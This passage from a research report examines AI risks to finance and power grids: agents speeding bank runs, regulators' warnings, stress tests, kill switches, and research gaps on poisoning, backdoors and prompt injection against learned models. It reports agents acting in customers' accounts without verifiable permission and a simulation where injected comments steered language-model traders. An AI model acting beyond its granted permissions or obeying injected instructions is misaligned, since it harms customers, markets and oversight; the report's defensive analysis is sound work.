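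Now suppose that 100,000 of the bank's customers use this agent and have £20,000 each. When a rival raises its interest rate, the agents withdraw £2 billion within minutes, and the bank runs out of cash. If the agents had spread the withdrawals over five days, £400 million would have left each day. The bank could have paid everyone and still had £1 billion in cash at the end.

A stress test could reveal this problem if it included all the agents and the bank's limited cash, and it could also show whether staggering the transfers would prevent the shortage. Testing the agent on more past dates would not reveal the problem, because few customers used agents then. A penetration test would also miss it, because nobody breaks in. An attacker might start the same run by publishing a false interest rate, so the company should also make its agents check rates against an independent source.

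### What the authorities have observed and what they fear

Official warnings about AI in finance combine observations with judgements about what might follow. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, proposed 12 practices for using AI responsibly. On 7 July, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, published a warning about cyberattacks, announced in *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (ESRB, 2026). The Bank of England published its half-yearly stability report the same day.

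Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, discussed AI agents and bank runs in a speech on 16 November (Barr, 2026, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*). The Bank of England committee responsible for the stability of the UK financial system met on 19 November, and the *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) sets out its views.

| Assessment | Observation | Judgement or warning |
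|---|---|---|
| FSB, June | Firms already use agents for fraud detection and customer service | More autonomous AI could amplify risks |
| ESRB, July | Advanced models can find software flaws and carry out whole cyberattacks | Cyber risk to the financial system is "severe", up from "elevated" in March |
| Bank of England, July | Models are getting better at exploiting flaws over several stages | Cyber and operational risks have increased |
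| Barr, November | Large banks found agents trying to act in customers' accounts without verifiable permission | Agents could speed up bank runs |
| Financial Policy Committee, November | Outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft showed how one provider can disrupt many firms | Agents that do more complex work are more likely to act against their developers' or users' intentions |

The two July assessments mainly concern AI that helps attackers break into ordinary software. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) reports that the ESRB based its warning on evidence of what the models can do. The board judged the resulting risk "severe", but did not estimate the probability of a crisis with that term.

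The FSB's proposals come closest to model validation. They cover the choice of model, data, explainability, performance and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The FSB calls them a menu of practices that firms could apply, and illustrates them with real cases. These cases can show that a practice is workable, but not how much it reduces losses. The FSB planned to publish a final version in October, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

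#### Agents and bank runs

Barr warned that agents could notice better interest rates or signs of trouble at a bank and move deposits before the bank or its supervisors could respond. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) also reports his concern that traders who rely on a few similar models could all react to the same manipulated input. But he said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. The unauthorised attempts that banks found show a current problem with permissions, but not that agents have caused a run.

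Bank runs can already be fast without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits. Agents could make runs worse by moving the money of people who would otherwise have left it in place. Deposit insurance gives savers less reason to flee a weak bank, but it would not stop an agent looking for a higher interest rate.

Barr's proposed safeguards include checking that a customer has agreed to each specific action and placing technical limits on what agents can do, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026). Permission checks would stop an agent from acting without authority. They would help less in the savings example, where every customer wanted the higher rate, unless customers had to approve each transfer as it happened. The same article reports that about 87% of respondents in the Federal Reserve's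 stability report named AI as a major risk, which measures their concern rather than the likelihood of a run.

#### What simulated AI investors did

Simulations in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article in the ECB's research bulletin, offer some evidence on whether AI investors would run. Investors that used Q-learning, the same method as the simulated traders that learned to collude, coordinated well but were prone to behaviour like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved differently from one another and were harder to predict.

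Language models could still be unsafe in a crisis. In Wang and Saxena's simulated share market, nearly all the language-model agents sold after a false headline. The two experiments gave the models different information and different decisions to make, so a supervisor would need to test the agents that firms use in the specific situation that concerns it.

### Has anyone run an AI stress test?

Researchers have simulated AI investors, but neither the Bank of England nor the ECB has published a completed market stress test of real firms' AI. British MPs pressed for one in January 2026. The House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms' conduct, ran no AI-specific cyber or market stress tests (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*). Jonathan Hall, an external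 member of the Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that an AI-specific market test would be valuable (Claims Journal, 2026, *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount*).

The Bank accepted part of the recommendation. In the April letter, Breeden agreed that stress tests are useful for understanding AI and described work on AI scenarios that would inform the Bank's wider stress tests. She did not commit the Bank to a separate AI test or give a date for one. By November the Bank was also adapting its exercises to test resilience against threats that use advanced AI. This partly meets the MPs' request for a cyber test, but it does not cover trading agents that all sell together.

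Project Logos is the work closest to a market test. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched it in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. Researchers will compare these agents with managers that follow fixed rules, examining how each group interprets information, divides its money between assets and responds to limits. They also plan to look for the causes of similar decisions, study whether those decisions amplify stress, and try ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The announcement contains no results.

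Logos could show which features of an agent encourage herding, but its agents may not have the same instructions, data or loss limits as those at real firms. Supervisors could therefore also ask firms to submit isolated copies of their own agents. The supervisors would then give all the copies the same news, calculate how their combined orders would move prices, and repeat the process with the new prices. Firms might object to revealing valuable trading methods, so supervisors would have to keep the copies secure and publish only combined results.

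The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that experts advising the Bank and the FCA warned against trying to forecast specific outcomes. They preferred wargaming, in which participants explore how a system might fail. This seems a sensible way for supervisors to test agents whose behaviour changes with each new model, although a wargame cannot show how often the failures it uncovers would occur.

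### Should supervisors be able to stop AI trading?

In *Agents of change*, a speech at an ECB conference on 30 June, Breeden (2026) asked whether AI trading needs guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a large price move, while a kill switch normally stops the orders of one firm or program. Breeden considered a version that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but raised it as a question for research and did not propose a rule.

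Firms already have to have some of these controls in place. Since 2018, EU rules have required firms that use algorithmic trading to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. Cancelling orders would help if one firm's agent failed, as Knight Capital's order system did. But the cancellations might come too late if agents at 50 firms made the same mistake and each firm waited to see whether its own losses were serious.

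Trading pauses are meant to give people time to check what has happened and buyers time to return, as they seem to have done after the brief pause in the 2010 flash crash. In March 2020, US exchanges paused all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after prices had fallen by 7%. On those days, prices never fell by 13%, the level that would have triggered a second pause. This is reassuring, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

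#### The case against halts

The prospect of a trading halt can make traders sell earlier. A trader who must sell today has a good reason to sell immediately if the price is close to the level at which trading stops. If many traders do this, they push the price to that level. AI agents might do this faster and more consistently than people, especially if they have learned from earlier halts.

China's experience in January 2016 suggests this danger is real. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four days of trading. On both days, prices fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators then suspended the rule. Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons, so the rule was probably not the only cause. The two thresholds were also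 unusually close together, which gave traders little time after the first pause. Project Logos could test the effect by telling some agents about a planned halt and checking whether they sell sooner than the others.

If a fault appeared in one supplier's language model, supervisors may also not know which firms' orders to stop. EU trading records identify the algorithm behind an order, but not necessarily the outside language model it relies on. From March 2027 British firms must report more about the suppliers they depend on, which will help to reveal shared dependencies. A list of suppliers would not show how much their models are trading at a given moment, but Kohli's proposed encrypted totals of agents' trades would help to show this.

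Stopping every AI trading program would avoid having to identify the faulty one, but it would also remove programs that are buying. If those programs are important market makers, prices might fall further. Firms that use AI to offset their risks could also be left exposed. The automatic freeze worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but other traders in that market continued to buy. An attacker might also trigger the shutdown deliberately, so the switch would need protection against false data and a quick way to restart trading.

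One member of the Bank and FCA's expert group suggested stronger controls for consumer agents, including kill switches. Stopping agents from moving deposits might give a bank time to raise cash, but customers could take the halt as a sign that their money was in danger and start moving it themselves. A permanent daily limit on agents' transfers might cause less alarm, because customers would already know about it.

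### Are the existing rules enough?

Many supervisors prefer to apply existing rules to AI before writing new ones. In April, Breeden defended the Bank's approach of regulating the results firms achieve, whatever technology they use, and noted that firms had welcomed it. Their approval is weak evidence that the rules control risk, since firms also benefit from lighter regulation. But general rules do have an advantage, because a requirement to validate models still applies when the models change.

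The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets take a similar position on cyber risk. ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026) calls DORA and the AI Act a "solid foundation" but expresses concern about how quickly attackers could use AI on a large scale. Faster testing and repairs may therefore matter more than new legal duties.

Autonomous agents are harder to fit into this approach. In June, Breeden said that existing frameworks had not anticipated them and that a person could not realistically approve every action. The FSB also accepts that people cannot continuously review everything agents do, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A second AI could check more transactions than human staff, but if it used the same model as the first, it might make the same mistakes, as the safety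 adviser in the simulated nuclear control room may have done. Fixed limits on transfers and losses would be a more independent check.

Britain also has a regime for supervising outside companies whose failure could threaten the financial system. MPs wanted the Treasury to bring the main AI and cloud providers under it by the end of 2026, but it had designated none by April. In November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the regime would address only some of the risks from advanced AI. The regime is designed to reduce the harm from a provider's failure or disruption, but a provider's model could lead many firms to sell at once while its service ran normally.

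## What the published research covers and leaves out

Many utilities and banks that plan their own tests will start with the attacks that researchers have published, so their tests could miss attacks that researchers have neglected. Literature reviews show roughly where researchers have focused, but each review covers only the papers that fit its search terms and selection rules.

### What a count of 226 sources shows

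Thapa and colleagues screened 250 records on AI and the security of critical infrastructure, mostly from January 2015 to January 2026, and kept 226. They assigned each source to one or more of their five risk dynamics.

| Subject | Sources | Share of the 226 |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities for attack and defence | 157 | 69% |
| Routes for compromising data, models or suppliers | 65 | 29% |
| Who or what controls the outcome | 40 | 18% |
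| Organisations' capacity to respond | 35 | 15% |
| Spread between systems | 23 | 10% |

Thapa and colleagues warn that these counts measure how much public evidence exists, not how often incidents happen or how much they matter. Failures that spread between systems may have the fewest sources because they are hard to observe and confirm, but a single one could do more harm than thousands of fraudulent emails. The first row also includes attackers' use of AI to write malware or fraudulent emails, so it overstates how much work concerns attacks on AI systems.

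The keyword search favoured recent kinds of AI because it required a term such as "frontier AI", "large language models" or "agentic AI", together with terms for infrastructure and security. A paper on false data injection against a neural-network forecast might contain none of the AI terms. The infrastructure terms covered industrial control but not banks or trading. The researchers also searched by publication venue and followed references, which may have recovered some of the missing papers. The counts do not separate energy from finance, so they cannot show which sector has received more attention.

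### Reviews of attacks on learned models

A search with broader AI terms produces a different mix of studies. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies, of which 55 use AI to detect attacks and 46 attack the AI itself. Of those 46, 35 concern poisoning and evasion, and 11 concern extraction, in which an attacker copies a model or works out what data it learned from. Limits on how often outsiders can query a model make extraction harder. The review has no category for prompt injection, and it includes only open-access, peer-reviewed papers in English, which excludes much of the recent work on language-model agents.

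*Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2024) examines 34 papers in detail. Nearly all studied attacks that make a model give wrong answers. Only two studied attacks that make a model useless, both by corrupting its training data, and neither studied exhausting its computing resources, which could delay an urgent warning. Twenty of the papers tested an attacker with full knowledge of the model, and ten of those tested no other kind. *HKD-ACPA* (2026) finds the same bias in newer work, where most attacks on learned detectors assume either full access or repeated queries to the live system. Its simulated attacker needs only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs, so utilities have reason to protect old alarm logs as well as the model.

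#### Few papers share working code

Only six of the 34 papers (18%) provided source code, compared with 39% of machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Sánchez and colleagues could run the code from only one of the six without changes, and all three of them had co-written that paper. The Swiss demand-forecast experiment was another of the six, but its public code was missing files, so they could not check its results. The results may still be right, but other researchers would have to rebuild much of the experiment before they could test a new defence against the same attack. The sample ends in 2023, and sharing may have improved since.

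#### Many tests leave out physical limits

Sánchez and colleagues also found a lack of attacks carried out from start to finish on realistic equipment. An intrusion detector might, for example, use the length of a network message as an input. A researcher can increase that number in a dataset, but a real attacker would have to send a longer message that the equipment still accepted. The review found little work on substations, where such details matter a great deal.

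*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) measured how attack results change when altered readings must obey the grid's physics. On its simulated grids, ordinary bad-data detection flagged every set of readings altered without regard to physics. Attacks that obeyed the physics also carried over less well from one model to another. When the changes to the readings were small, these transferred attacks kept about a fifth of their effect on tree-based models on a 14-node grid and a third on a 118-node grid. Attackers who knew the target model could still fool it. With larger changes, random noise alone made most of the models useless, so a successful attack of that size would be weak evidence of the attacker's skill.

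A realistic test needs realistic inputs, but it also has to measure how the model's errors would affect the system. Xie finds that many power-system studies report a model's accuracy or cost savings without working out what its errors would do to voltage, frequency or reserves. Xie doesn't say how many, and some experiments do measure the effects of errors, such as disconnected customers or the extra cost of dispatch.

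#### The main finance survey

The finance survey by Zeng and colleagues lists 17 kinds of attack: six on training, four evasion attacks, four forms of prompt injection and three uses of deepfakes (faked images, video or sound). Some of the work it cites comes from outside finance, such as general research on fooling face recognition. Its third stage is called "operation, monitoring, and feedback", yet all seven attacks listed there are prompt injection or deepfakes, and none targets the feedback loop. The survey does list as open problems manipulation that persists as a firm keeps retraining its model and attacks that corrupt the signals the firm uses to monitor it. It adds that private data make experiments hard to repeat and that many defences have been tested only on simplified benchmarks.

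### Coverage by attack class

The next table draws on these reviews, the studies and incidents described in earlier sections, and targeted searches of public papers and official documents up to early December 2026. "Studied" means several separate studies address the subject directly. "Thin" means one or two studies, or only closely related work. "None found" means no public study turned up, though one may exist. The marks show the amount of evidence, not its quality.

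| Attack class | Grid: mathematics and rule-based simulation | Grid: experiments on AI | Grid: incidents | Finance: mathematics and rule-based simulation | Finance: experiments on AI | Finance: incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Thin | Studied | None found | Thin | Studied | None found |
| Data poisoning | None found | Studied | None found | Thin | Studied | None found |
| Backdoor | None found | Thin | None found | None found | Thin | None found |
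| Prompt injection | None found | Thin | None found | Thin | Studied | Thin |
| False data injection | Studied | Studied | None found | Thin | Studied | Thin |
| Feedback-loop manipulation | Studied | Thin | None found | Studied | Studied | Thin |

Two kinds of evidence would add little to the table because each would have the same entry in every cell. Expert analysis would be marked "studied" throughout, since analysts have described all six classes in both sectors. Tests before deployment would be marked "none found", since the searches found no published results from an attack test on a named system about to enter service.

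The incident columns cover attacks whose mechanism investigators or reporters could identify. A few of these were in finance, including the false Associated Press tweet and the theft from a cryptocurrency agent. The known attacks on grids involved stolen logins, malware or damage to equipment, none of which belongs to these six classes.

### Failures that pass between electricity and finance

The searches found no public study that follows an AI failure from the electricity system into the financial system or back. The closest studies cover only part of that path. Kortmann and Cramer simulated attacks on electricity-price forecasts and measured the cost to factories, but held market prices fixed. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (2026) models failures that spread between power and communications, but doesn't include finance.

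The missing link could be a sudden demand for cash. Suppose a utility has agreed on an exchange to sell 1 million megawatt-hours next winter at £80 each. If corrupted forecasts push the market price to £100, the exchange may demand £20 million in cash as security. The utility still owns its power stations and may lose nothing in the end, but it must find the money at once, perhaps by selling other assets. Soaring energy prices led to similar demands in 2022 without an AI failure, and several European governments offered utilities emergency loans or guarantees.

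Researchers would have to simulate a grid, an electricity market and the firms' cash together to study this properly. These normally belong to separate fields, and much of the data is private. In the meantime, it would help for firms to hold more cash. Another defence, described by Zografopoulos and colleagues, is to forecast prices as a range of likely values, so that data far outside the range can prompt a check for corrupted inputs.

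### One model used by many operators

Widespread reliance on a few general-purpose models could cause common-mode failures in several sectors at once, including finance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The searches found no experiment in which several electricity operators shared a compromised model. The nearest analysis, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), considers agents at every level of a smart grid, from groups of small generators to the links between countries. It assumes that network operators already use agents for advanced tasks, but most of them report more cautious use. Xia studied a smaller version of the problem, in which an agent and its safety check rely on the same measurements.

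Finance has more theory. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove that adding firms does not dilute a risk they all share. Suppose each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any month. If the failures are independent, five or more firms fail in about 0.3% of months. If every failure comes from one shared model, all 100 fail in 1% of months. Both cases average one failure a month, but a financial system could absorb the first pattern far more easily. A shared model is also a more attractive target when the attacker's reward grows with the number of users and the cost of the attack does not.

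Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that only prevention can, for example by limiting dependence on any one model. This conclusion rests partly on the proof's assumption that reviewers cannot stop an irreversible action. Detection could still help a great deal with actions that people can delay or undo, such as trades that an exchange can cancel. The paper uses illustrative numbers and does not establish how to estimate them from real markets.

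#### Do models from one supplier make the same mistakes?

*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a paper on US banks, assumes that banks' decisions become more alike when their AI suppliers overlap. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on seven language models, which each made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value, then measured how closely the remainders agreed. More capable models agreed more, but models from the same provider did not agree significantly more than models from different providers. The comparison used only 21 pairs, and each model appeared in six of them, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

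The agreement limits how much a mixture of models can help:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's unexplained decisions, N is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between them. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the second term, which does not shrink as N grows, at 0.010. Seven models would therefore reduce the variance to about 0.012, compared with 0.003 if the models were independent.

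The researchers also simulated a market for one share. With ordinary commentary, prices followed the share's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. In another test, every model read eight comments a round claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader except the market maker was a language model, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the models to trade on the lower value, so the test combines false information with prompt injection.

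Each of those markets used only one language model, so the experiment cannot show whether using several suppliers would have helped. Kohli compared suppliers, but with simulated agents that followed formulas. The searches found no experiment that used real language models from several suppliers and compromised one of them. This gap matters because similar ordinary decisions across models are a different problem from a poisoned update, which reaches only one supplier's customers, however similar the other models are. Operators can reduce the risk from a poisoned update by installing each update at a few sites first.

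### Combined and adaptive attacks

Most experiments test one attack at a time. Thapa and colleagues argue that a real attacker might combine poisoned data, prompt injection, help from an insider and interference with physical equipment. Combined attacks can get past a check that would catch each one alone. Suppose a utility compares its demand forecast with metered demand and investigates any difference above 5%. Raising either figure alone by 10% triggers the check, but raising both by 10% does not. Comparing them with a third, independent source would reveal the error.

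The searches found no test of a combination like this against a whole control room or trading firm. Na and colleagues came closest in finance by letting an attacker reach two analyst agents at once, but both attacks were of the same kind. In the simulated nuclear plant, some attacks came during a coolant leak, which is closer to timing an attack for an emergency than to combining methods.

Somewhat more research covers attackers who adapt to defences. In one simulated market, a spoofing program learned to evade increasingly effective detectors, and in the nuclear simulation the attacker wrote new messages for each model. Zeng and colleagues report that Zhan and colleagues (2025) defeated existing defences against prompt injection by taking each defence into account when designing the attack, though that work concerned agents in general. In grid control, Pan and colleagues kept the attacker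 fixed. A more demanding test would let the attacker and defender take turns improving, with results reported after each round.

### False advice and recovery without the AI

Many safety plans rely on a person to reject bad advice. The searches found no public experiment that measured how often grid operators or trading staff accept advice that an attacker has corrupted. The nuclear simulation used a fixed program in place of a human supervisor, so it could not measure the effects of tiredness, trust or time pressure. Xie finds that researchers often discuss human oversight in general terms but rarely specify how an operator should intervene, handle alarms or reverse a change.

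A useful experiment would need a fair number of qualified operators, who are scarce and busy. If 30 of them each received one false recommendation and all rejected it, the true acceptance rate could still be almost 10%. Researchers could collect more data from each operator by repeating the test with different kinds of advice, but operators who know that some of it is false may become unusually careful.

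The searches also found no measured trial in which a control room or bank lost an AI tool it relied on and had to carry on without it. After the attacks in Ukraine and Poland, crews restored service by hand, but they did not have to replace a failed AI system. Thapa and colleagues suggest timing the whole response, from the first unsafe output until staff confirm that they have contained the problem. A detector that reacts in two seconds is of little use if staff then need 20 minutes to find out who may switch the model off. An unannounced simulator exercise could measure this delay and show whether staff still remember the manual procedure.

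### Could the missing studies be secret?

Some of the studies missing from the published research probably exist, so a gap in it is weak evidence that nobody has examined the problem. Banks do not publish the weaknesses they find in their fraud models, utilities treat grid data as confidential, and the US energy testbeds have not published results. Intelligence agencies may also have studied attacks that involve several sectors.

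Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of results from real banks and control rooms, but a poorer one for the lack of simple simulations, because anyone can combine a public test grid with a toy market. The difficulty of working across fields seems a more likely reason for the lack of simulations.

Secret studies also help fewer people. A large bank may know from its own tests how its credit model fails, but a small lender that buys a similar model cannot learn from tests the bank keeps secret. Outsiders also cannot check the results, and the problems with shared code suggest that such checks matter.

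### How tests differ from working systems

Even a well-studied defence may be hard to use. Thapa and colleagues compared the usual conditions of AI security research with those that infrastructure operators face:

| Typical research test | Working system | Consequence for a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can stop and restart the model | Service must continue, and there is little time for maintenance | Staff must be able to add or remove it without an outage |
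| The data are complete and in one format | Old equipment produces data in mixed formats, with gaps | Its checks must tolerate missing data |
| Researchers can inspect and retrain the model | A supplier keeps the design and training data private | The operator must rely mainly on controls around the model |
| Analysis can take as long as necessary | Some decisions must take less than half a second | Fast, fixed rules have to act first |
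| A false alarm lowers a score | A false alarm can stop equipment and make staff distrust the system | It must raise very few of them |

Closed models rule out some of the best-tested defences. Adversarial training worked well in several of the grid and fraud experiments, but a utility or bank cannot use it if only the supplier can retrain the model. The customer can still put controls around the model and ask for a digital signature on each update. Thapa and colleagues point out that a signature proves where a model came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it behaves safely.

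Some experiments also attack a kind of model that few grid operators have installed, because they still use old equipment. Kim and colleagues cite an observation by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that real grids still rely mainly on physics-based algorithms. The experiments are useful early warnings, but their success rates don't measure a utility's present risk.

The evidence for this mismatch comes largely from government reports, industry documents and workshops with practitioners. These are good sources on what operators find difficult, but they do not show how often a given difficulty stops a defence from working. Researchers could find out by installing the same defence in an ordinary laboratory simulation and in a testbed with old equipment, incomplete data and a supplier's closed model.
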